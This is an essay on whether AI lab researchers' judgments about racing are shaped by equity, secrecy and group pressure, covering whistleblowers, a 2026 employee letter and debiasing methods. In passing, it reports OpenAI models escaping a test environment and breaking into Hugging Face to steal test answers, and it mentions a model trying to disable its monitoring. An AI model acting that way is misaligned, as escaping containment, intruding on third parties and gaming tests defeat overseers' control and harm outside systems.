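Courts sometimes accept a statement as evidence partly because it hurt the person who made it, since people seldom tell lies that damage themselves. The best-known example at an AI lab is Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and quit in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it got closer to AGI.

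OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement. According to a Vox report that Willison (2024) quotes, the agreement banned them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and estimated that the equity would have been about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

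After Vox reported the terms, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In the same reply, which appears in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained documents that cast doubt on that denial because, Gizmodo reports, Altman and other executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Kokotajlo may have kept his shares, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

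His refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right about OpenAI. In June 2024 he helped organize a group of whistleblowers, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that his only specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer adds that agreements with OpenAI may have prevented the group from saying more, and Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality terms he accepted when he joined.

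The exit agreement also made it hard to interpret what other people said as they left. When Sutskever resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial." He may have believed it, but someone who believed the opposite would have had good reason to write the same thing or keep quiet.

Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team with Sutskever, resigned the same week and did criticize the company. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic later that month, so he had an interest in how people compared the two companies. But his claim about computing power concerns something he saw directly, and a person from the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the computing power it had promised the team.

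In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published that June, 13 current and former lab employees asked companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Neel Nanda, at Google DeepMind, was the only current lab employee who signed by name.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, a few weeks after Ngo wrote that nobody had publicly quit over the company's change of strategy. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He was worried about the pressure to race and about models becoming harder to monitor, but he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, which makes him more credible because it weakened his case.

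Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, where he worked before. Many former staff have a similar interest. One who had just started his own company told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up OpenAI shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he worried about them, though he suspected most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on theirs. Coxon's warning covered the whole industry, so it went against his interest in OpenAI too, unless talk of danger makes AI companies more valuable by making their products sound powerful. People accuse the labs of using such talk for that purpose, which Coxon denied in his resignation post. It is often harder than it first appears to tell whether a statement serves the speaker's interests.

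Coxon also got support from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger kept his job and presumably his shares, so he gave up less than Coxon. But he knows more about the company's plans than Coxon, who spent four months there, and an employee trying to please investors would not admit that the company has no plan.

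Three weeks later, OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that the case involved their work with an outside evaluation group, and that all three had been posting regularly about AI safety. OpenAI may have had good grounds, but outsiders can't easily check because the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, as Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. Whatever the reason for the firings, colleagues now have more cause to keep quiet, so outsiders can infer less from their silence and more from an objection.

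Staff can still object and win. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised $50 million to a political group that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI rules. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes how Brockman withdrew his support after a backlash. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages and credits the staff with his reversal.

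### The letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI able to automate AI research might improve faster than people could understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." By early August, Willison (2026) had counted 1,324 names.

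The letter seems to contradict the claim that lab staff favor speed, and some signatories' comments certainly do. Leo Gao, who had listed the ways labs distort thinking about safety, wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder.

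But most signatories did not have to oppose their employer. Amodei signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing was probably harder at Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs' talk of "doom" on the day his chief scientist signed. A signature from Meta is therefore better evidence of personal conviction than one from Anthropic.

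The signatories also asked for very little. They did not call on any company to slow down at the time, and Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, said that many of those he had spoken to "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired the wording for going about as far as it could without losing important signatories. The wording may have been good politics, but a text that people with very different views can sign reveals less about what each of them thinks.

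The same post quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures on the first evening by each company's headcount on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and related Google staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

In November 2023, by contrast, more than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The other 96 percent of staff in the table don't necessarily favor speed. Many of them don't do research, and some may not have heard of the letter by that evening. Anthropic's higher share could mean that its staff worry more, or that people sign more readily after their chief executive does.

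The letter is reasonable evidence against the broad claim that lab staff think faster AI development is safer, but very weak evidence against the narrower claim that they have persuaded themselves to accept their own lab's part in the race. The signatories wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Someone can sign the letter and still believe that their lab has to keep up until governments reach an agreement, which is one of the usual arguments for speed.

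Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded more bluntly: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is a fair challenge to the chief executives who signed, but not to an engineer with no say in whether the company stops. It is also irrelevant to whether governments should develop the tools.

In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, the programmer O'Callahan (2026), one of the signatories, replied to people who suspected ulterior motives. He says he signed because he agreed with the statement, and he believes everyone he knows who signed is sincere. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson similarly describes the OpenAI staff he met as "smart and earnest and dead serious," although he mostly met people concerned with safety. Both are probably right, but people engaged in motivated reasoning are usually sincere. Aaronson himself thinks it fair to ask whether good intentions can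 survive bad incentives.

### Inside knowledge and its effects

The best reason to listen to insiders is that they know things other people don't. They see models months before the public does, and they know which tests a model failed and how the company responded. *A Right to Warn*, written by lab employees, argues that this knowledge puts staff among the few people who can hold a lab accountable.

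Secret knowledge can also make people worse judges. In late 1968, Daniel Ellsberg warned Henry Kissinger, who was about to become Richard Nixon's national security adviser, that officials with access to secrets stop learning from everyone else. He said Kissinger would come to see people without that access as fools. Kissinger would also have to hide what he knew from them, so he would think mainly about what he wanted them to believe. Ellsberg said he had seen this in his superiors, his colleagues and himself, and that it could turn a person into "something like a moron."

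About two years later, after the American invasion of Cambodia, Ellsberg urged Kissinger to read the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of earlier decisions about Vietnam. Kissinger doubted there was anything to learn from them, because "we make policy very differently now." He said the government had gone into Cambodia for very complicated reasons. Ellsberg answered that there had been very complicated reasons for every rotten decision of the past 20 years, and that they were mostly the same reasons.

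This is Ellsberg's own account, and it reflects well on him. But conditions at AI labs are similar. Researchers can't tell outsiders much about unreleased models, and they can easily think that a critic who hasn't seen those models has nothing to add. The critic may know less, but that is a poor reason to ignore an argument that doesn't depend on secret information.

Insiders do not always have better information. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

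Insiders should be trusted more on some questions than on others. A researcher who says that a model tried to disable its monitoring, or that a safety team didn't get the chips it was promised, is reporting something few other people could have seen. The researcher has no such advantage in judging whether the lab's speed makes the world safer. That depends on how rivals and governments would have acted if the lab had moved more slowly, and a historian of arms races or an official in Beijing might know more about that.

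### Bias or a different starting point

If lab researchers favor speed more than outsiders do, they may be biased, or they may have started with different beliefs. These explanations are hard to tell apart because even unbiased people should judge the same evidence differently if they start with different beliefs.

Suppose a new study finds that a past speed-up helped safety. Before seeing the result, Alice and Bob both thought the study was equally likely to be sound, in which case it is always right, or worthless, in which case it is no better than a coin toss. Alice also thought there was an 80 percent chance that the speed-up had helped, so she should now think the study is sound with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 62 percent. Bob thought there was a 20 percent chance, so his probability should be 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 29 percent. Bob will call the study dubious, Alice will call it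 fairly good, and each may suspect the other of bias, even though both have followed the rules of probability.

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that this problem affects many well-known studies of political bias. Researchers in these studies show Democrats and Republicans the same information, and each group judges it more favorably when it suits their side. But the groups already held different beliefs about the facts, so the result could come from those beliefs rather than from what people wanted to be true. Researchers can't rule this out by randomizing who sees which information, because they can't randomize which party people belong to.

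The economist Michael Thaler avoided the problem in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). He asked Americans to estimate figures on politically charged subjects, such as crime and immigration, choosing numbers they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low. Each person then saw a message saying that the true figure was higher, or lower, than their estimate. They had to judge whether the message came from a source whose messages were always true or one whose messages were always false.

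An unbiased person should learn nothing about the source from this message, whatever they believed beforehand. They had said that "higher" and "lower" were equally likely, so either message was as likely to come from the liar as from the truthful source. People still put about 9 percentage points more trust in messages that favored their own party. Different starting beliefs can't explain that gap, so it is good evidence that people's wishes affect their judgment.

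Someone could run Thaler's test on AI researchers, using questions that matter to the case for speed and have known answers, such as how much rival labs increased their spending in the year after a major release. If lab staff put more trust in messages that made their employer look good, and similar researchers elsewhere didn't, prior beliefs would not easily explain the difference.

Nobody seems to have published a large survey comparing safety researchers at labs with those elsewhere, which would at least show how far apart their views are. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024, found the field more divided than an outsider might expect. For example, some thought the safety community had been wrong to support the leading AI companies because this fed the race, while others thought it had been wrong to call for a pause. The sample is too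 small and too informally chosen to compare employers. But it does show that safety researchers disagree about speed for many reasons, so an outsider shouldn't assume that anyone who defends a lab's pace is motivated by their salary.

### Outside critics

Opinions from critics of the labs should be discounted in the same way. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, who owned a competing lab. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees. Markov was working at Anthropic by then (Fortune, 2025). He had been in a position to know, and his claim may be true, but he had an interest in OpenAI's reputation, as OpenAI's own staff did.

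Other critics have no stake in any company but have a reputation for criticism. Karpf joked that his readers would have seen Amodei's essay and wondered when he was "going to yell about this." If they could predict his disapproval before he had read the essay, that disapproval shouldn't change their minds much, though his reasons might. His agreement that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous is more informative, because he usually attacks what technology executives write.

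Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants the world to stop building more powerful AI. He went through *Pacing the Frontier* clause by clause and thought it played down the danger, as he would have thought of almost any statement that a thousand lab employees could agree to sign. But he called the passage about AI accelerating beyond people's control "Solid!" and was heartened that so many employees agreed on it.

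## How researchers and labs can guard their judgment

Knowing about the problem doesn't protect a person from it. In 2026 Ngo accepted a job offer from a research group called Resolution, which later withdrew the offer. He then wrote that accepting had been a significant mistake, because he hadn't thought carefully enough about how joining might do harm. He often discusses how incentives skew people's thinking, but he had failed to allow for this in his own case. Safeguards therefore have to work for people who don't feel biased, and they are easiest to apply before a researcher starts the job.

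### Before taking the job

Ngo proposes in *What just happened?* that people who make complicated decisions should state their cruxes. They should admit when a crux proves false and announce publicly when they have swapped one for another. He wants individuals to do this in their own names, because no one person has to answer for a group statement.

The best evidence for writing things down early comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same period, but researchers who can choose their measure of success after seeing the data have more room to find a benefit.

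Registration is also easy to evade. A team led by Ben Goldacre checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. Only nine had reported everything correctly. The rest had dropped outcomes or added new ones without saying so, although the journals had promised to prevent this.

Marks advises people considering a lab job to talk it over with thoughtful people who don't work at an AI developer. He warns that lab staff may select favorable evidence, or overstate how much good the company or the applicant's work would do. Marks leads a team at Anthropic, so this warning applies to him too. He also thinks accelerating a favorite lab is very unlikely to be anyone's best way to improve the world, and names groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute as substantially better options. An outside adviser who hopes to work at the same lab, or who has never approved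 of anyone joining a lab, is less helpful.

### A record for one job offer

Suppose a researcher has an offer from a lab's safety team and would start in January 2027. Their record could fit on a page. (The details are invented.)

| Crux | Probability | Review date | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab will let my team publish findings that make its models look bad | 75% | December 2027 | The lab blocks such a paper, or holds it for over 90 days, for any reason except security |
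| The lab will delay a release if its safety tests are unfinished | 60% | June 2028 | It releases a leading model before finishing a test that its policy required when I joined |
| My work will do more for safety than for sales | 70% | December 2027 | An outsider who reads my work log finds that over half my hours went into things the lab sells |

The researcher also has to decide in advance what to do if a crux fails. If the three cruxes are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 32 percent. So at least one failure is likely even if the researcher's estimates are perfect, and someone who hasn't planned for it will be tempted to treat it as a minor disappointment. The researcher might write that one failure means meeting with two outside readers within a month, and two failures mean resigning within three months. Under these estimates, the chance of having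 to resign is about 24 percent.

Every condition in the table can be evaded. A lab won't need to block any papers if its team learns not to write the ones it would block, so the first condition should also count it as a failure if the team submits none. The second condition refers to the policy on the day the researcher joined because a company could later revise its policy to stop requiring the missing test. Anthropic has revised its own rules. Under the third condition, a researcher can record a year spent making a chatbot more pleasant as "alignment" work.

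A condition can go out of date, for example if the test it relies on turns out to be useless. The researcher can then change it, provided they keep the old version, give a reason, and make the change before they know whether the lab has met the condition. It is better still if an outside reader decides whether the lab has met it and the researcher only supplies the facts. The researcher could still choose a lenient reader, though, and even a strict reader can't properly judge a condition as vague as "I'll leave if the company becomes reckless."

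The record should also show which probabilities the researcher took from someone else. *The problem of graceful deference* argues that people can't avoid deferring on most questions and can only choose which ones to investigate first. If the 60 percent in the second row comes from a friend on the release team, the researcher should write the friend's name beside it. Then a reader can question the friend's reasons, and the researcher knows which number to check first.

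### Once inside

Gao thinks the labs and the forum LessWrong distort people's thinking in roughly opposite directions, so he suggests spending time in both and trying to correct for each. One objection is that people can always place themselves in the sensible middle by choosing the two extremes. Gao agreed that the middle position isn't right in general.

A single conversation with critics probably won't reduce a researcher's bias much. The debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' experiment kept most of their bias after an hour of hearing opposing arguments. In 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month. The viewers learned things that Fox had covered little and moderated some of their opinions, but most of the change had faded two months after the payments stopped. A lab researcher would likewise need regular contact with critics for as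 long as they held the job.

Marks tests his own work by asking how he would feel if his research were published. If he would be glad for every AI developer to have it, he probably wasn't doing it to put Anthropic ahead. The test detects only that motive, so research that makes every lab's models more profitable would pass.

Ngo suggests a broader test, in which people choose as if they were choosing for many others, because colleagues copy them, their choices set norms, and people who reason alike tend to act alike. He expects anyone who does this to be less willing to join an unethical organization to limit its harm, or to race "because we're the good guys." He compares arguments about marginal impact to the reasoning of investors who believe the market is in a bubble but promise to sell before it bursts, each of whom makes the bubble bigger.

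But the test can give either answer, depending on who counts as "everyone." The critic who wanted worried people inside the labs had imagined all of them staying away, and another reader noticed that this was Ngo's test with the opposite result. If "everyone" means the few hundred people who could lead a safety team, their joint refusal might slow a lab down or leave it with worse safeguards. If it also includes the engineers who build the models, the lab would have to stop. A person who picks the group after seeing which answer it gives learns nothing from the test, so the choice of group belongs in the written record too.

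### Dissent inside a group

Telling people to be objective does very little. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies suggesting opposite answers to whether it deterred murder. Students tended to find the study they agreed with more convincing, and their views became more extreme. Asking students to be as fair as possible made no difference. But the bias disappeared when the researchers told another group to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

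When a model passes a safety test, a lab's reviewers could ask whether they would have trusted the same test had the model failed. But overdoing this could backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that it had been bound to happen, apparently because ten were hard to think of. Listing two did not have this effect.

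Many organizations appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this with real disagreement. Groups that included a person who sincerely held a minority view came up with more and better ideas than groups with an appointed advocate. This was true even when the advocate believed what they were arguing, perhaps because everyone knew they were playing a part. So a lab gets more from hiring and keeping people who actually disagree with its strategy than from assigning someone to attack it. Hiring managers don't usually look for such people, and colleagues may not enjoy working with them.

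Anonymous polls let people express doubts they won't voice openly. In the earlier example, ten researchers privately put the chance that speed helps at 40 percent but reported 60 to please their leader. An anonymous poll might have revealed their real estimate. Anonymity is hard to guarantee on a team of seven, so an outside firm should run the poll and publish results only for larger groups.

Polls do less to correct wishful thinking. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied internal prediction markets, where employees bet on questions about their company, at Google, Ford and a third firm. The markets' forecasts had an average squared error up to 25 percent lower than those of the firms' own experts. But Google's employees overpriced outcomes that were good for Google, and an earlier analysis found that this bias was strongest among new employees, especially after the share price had risen.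 A lab should therefore ask its staff for forecasts it can score as well as opinions, and compare their answers with those of outsiders.

Leaders can also wait to give their opinion until others have spoken. In a 1991 field experiment, Lance Anderson and William Balzer found that groups proposed more alternatives when their leader held back an opinion at first. This can work for a new question, such as whether to release a particular model next month. It is too late to do this for the general case for speed, because the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have published essays on it that their staff have read.

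### Disclosure and legal protection

A researcher who owns shares in a lab could disclose this before defending it. Readers should want to know, but disclosure can make the advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they had to disclose how they were paid. Guessers who were told about the conflict discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough, and did worse than those who weren't told. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned, or felt they needed to exaggerate to offset the warning.

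Disclosure seems to work better when people can avoid the conflict of interest. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could turn down a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A lab could apply this by letting staff choose cash instead of shares, and by keeping people with large shareholdings out of the final decision on whether a model is safe to release.

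California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report dangers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A catastrophe is, roughly, a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

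SB 53 doesn't extend this protection to someone who goes to a journalist or posts a warning online, and it doesn't cover most engineers. However, California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or violation. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026. US law also forbids publicly traded companies from retaliating against staff who report suspected fraud against shareholders. A federal bill from 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is broader than SB 53. It would cover contractors and former employees, and employers couldn't make people sign away their rights under it.

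These laws help a researcher who has found a falsified test result. They do little for one who thinks the whole company is going too fast, since that is usually neither illegal nor a specific danger, and no law helps a researcher who has talked themselves out of worrying.

### Ngo's strictest rule

Ngo would like the AI safety community to treat an appeal to "really-hard-to-evaluate counterfactuals" as rationalization by default. He would make an exception for people who have shown a lot of integrity, such as those who could be trusted to report their employer's misconduct or criticize their boss's research strategy when they thought it harmful. He thinks altruism and integrity are different things, so he doesn't count donations to charity or a vegan diet as evidence of integrity. He considers it much better evidence when someone stands up to powerful people and few others will.

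The rule exists because nobody can win the argument case by case. A researcher can always describe a world where things went worse without their project, and a critic can't disprove it. Ngo would put the burden of proof on the person whose career benefits from the claim.

One commenter replied that the rule would require far too much conformism. People with unusual plans would have to give them up or leave, and the community would lose many plans that might do good. Ngo answered that the community had already ossified, and that if its members couldn't find a better strategy, they should "go sit on a beach somewhere" rather than keep contributing to it. The commenter thought that safety research did much more good than harm, so it would be a loss if everyone stopped. Ngo's position depends most on how likely it is that a better alternative exists, and someone else asked him for that estimate.

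Another commenter accepted Ngo's worry but argued that people who can't trust their own reasoning should rely on standard methods that others can check, such as ordinary economics and established historical research. Ngo instead wants people to cultivate personal virtue and look for unconventional paths. Because these conclusions are opposed, the commenter wrote, "It's possible at least one of us is making a sign error." The commenter considered integrity a poor substitute for standard methods because people disagree about what it is and who has it. The commenter compared relying on such methods to the Calvinists' literal, systematic reading of the Bible, which they kept to because they believed sin had corrupted human judgment.

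Marginal analysis is a standard method in economics, but it has a weakness here, because three labs can each use it to conclude that their own launch made no difference. Still, the commenter is right that an exception for integrity would be hard to apply. People would tend to see integrity in those who agree with them, and the easiest way to show it would be to attack a lab in public, which already earns approval on the forum where Ngo publishes.

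The rule would also count against Ngo's side if people applied it evenly. Anyone who says that safety researchers sped up AI by several years relies on a counterfactual that is just as hard to evaluate. Ngo partly avoids this problem by not claiming to know that the acceleration was bad for the world, but others who cite his history are less careful.

A weaker rule would keep most of the benefit. Researchers could ignore a vague counterfactual, whether it is offered for or against a plan, until the speaker says who else would have acted, when, and how confident the speaker is. Nobody would have to accuse the speaker of rationalizing, and someone with an odd plan could still defend it by giving those details.

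### Changing the rewards

Kulveit doubts that any such standard can last if people keep losing money and status by following it, because their beliefs tend to shift toward whatever is rewarded. Some people resist this by putting their fear of AI above everything else they care about. Kulveit compares them to people who avoid sex for fear of hell, and thinks this state of mind is unhealthy and bad for conceptual research. He would rather change the incentives than ask people to make sacrifices.

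Ngo replied that he is writing for a small number of people who are close to managing it, and that a few leaders who do it well make it easier for everyone else. He is content for a community with high standards to stay small. A leader of PauseAI Germany who had quit a job and had almost no money left wrote that it didn't feel like a sacrifice at all. Such people exist, but a policy for thousands of lab employees can't depend on finding more of them, so Kulveit's argument is stronger for the labs.

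How to reward people for what they didn't do is less clear. One commenter suggested that researchers publish a hash of any dangerous idea they decide to keep quiet. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which reveals nothing about the text but lets anyone confirm later that it hasn't changed. Once somebody else publishes the idea, the researcher reveals the original text and gets the credit. Another commenter had considered this but gave up, because proving that an idea was good takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. A third pointed out that having the idea is only a small part of making it work.

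Funders could also pay people afterward for having been right. Ngo mentions that Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety work, gave money to some collaborators of Ben Hoffman, an early critic of the community's closeness to OpenAI, but not to Hoffman himself. Kulveit's group struggled for money after it held back its ideas in 2023. It has grown reasonably fast since its funding increased in 2026, but Kulveit doesn't think this changes his point. Another commenter suggested taking credit away from people who do harm, much as governments tax pollution, which avoids rewarding everyone who claims to have held back.

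Rules for companies could change incentives for many people at once. One of Marks's favorite proposals is to require labs to spend a substantial part of their computing power on research they publish. A safety researcher would have less reason to want their own lab to win if every lab got the results.

### Staying or resigning

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 showed how much attention one departure can get. Huamani reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. In his reply to Coxon, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Few people outside AI safety would have seen that estimate if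 Coxon had raised his concerns in a meeting instead.

The Wall Street Journal covered Coxon's resignation on the day he announced it, which is far more attention than most resignations get. One observer pointed out that such an article takes time to prepare, so he must have found a journalist beforehand. After an earlier round of departures, Tech Brew (2026) doubted that employees who "gesture vaguely" at the danger would be the ones to stop it. A resignation is easier to act on when it concerns a particular decision. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee objects to Google selling cloud services to US homeland security agencies after federal officers had killed two people. Readers can check that complaint and take a side on it, though the former employee admits to defying the company without success.

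In the week Coxon left, another writer urged lab employees to refuse harmful work, say why, and let the company decide whether to fire them, rather than resign in protest. The writer argued that refusing is harder on employees than quitting, since they risk being fired every day and may never work at a lab again, so it is a stronger signal of sincerity. Firing someone for refusing on moral grounds would look terrible to colleagues and investors, so managers might negotiate instead, and that would change something at the company.

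Critics expected managers to simply move the person to a harmless job and wait for a mistake that justified dismissal. They also pointed out that outsiders can easily verify a resignation but can't tell whether someone who stays is resisting or has just found a comfortable reason to keep the salary. Refusal is especially hard for safety staff because their individual tasks seldom look wrong. Colleagues will think that someone who turns down ordinary safety work over the company's general direction has stopped working. One researcher joined OpenAI having already decided not to work on capabilities, and it went well, but they credited an easygoing manager, a different company culture and the reputation they already had.

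Researchers can stay at a lab and still speak out, as the signatories of the July letter did. They can go further and say that they work there only because others are racing, and that they would prefer everyone to stop. Some people who talk to politicians think such statements would make a difference if many lab employees made them. A skeptic replied that a handful of statements would add little, since Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has been giving similar warnings for years.

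The choice also depends on where else the person could go. Marks thinks it plausible that some safety researchers should leave the labs for outside research groups or government institutes, but would decide case by case. A commenter who disagreed with much of the criticism of Anthropic still thought most of its technical staff would have more impact at an independent or government evaluator. Someone whose work needs access to unreleased models would lose more by leaving.

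A researcher deciding whether to stay at a lab has to rely on judgment that the job may have changed. After three years, the belief "I can do more good here" may be true, but a researcher whose mind the job had slowly changed would believe it too. Conditions for staying that the researcher wrote down before joining are most useful at this point, because the researcher had no shares in the lab to lose when writing them.

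Ngo doesn't claim much credit for when he left OpenAI. He says he left mainly because the company dissolved his team, and that he could have stayed with less freedom. He thinks he deserves more credit for leaving DeepMind in 2020 to do research at Cambridge, when he had less money and prestige. In his view, almost all the good that came of his and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI was that they learned to deal with people who weren't being straightforward with them, which neither had planned on when they joined. He believes that most of the alignment researchers there got worse at dealing with such people.
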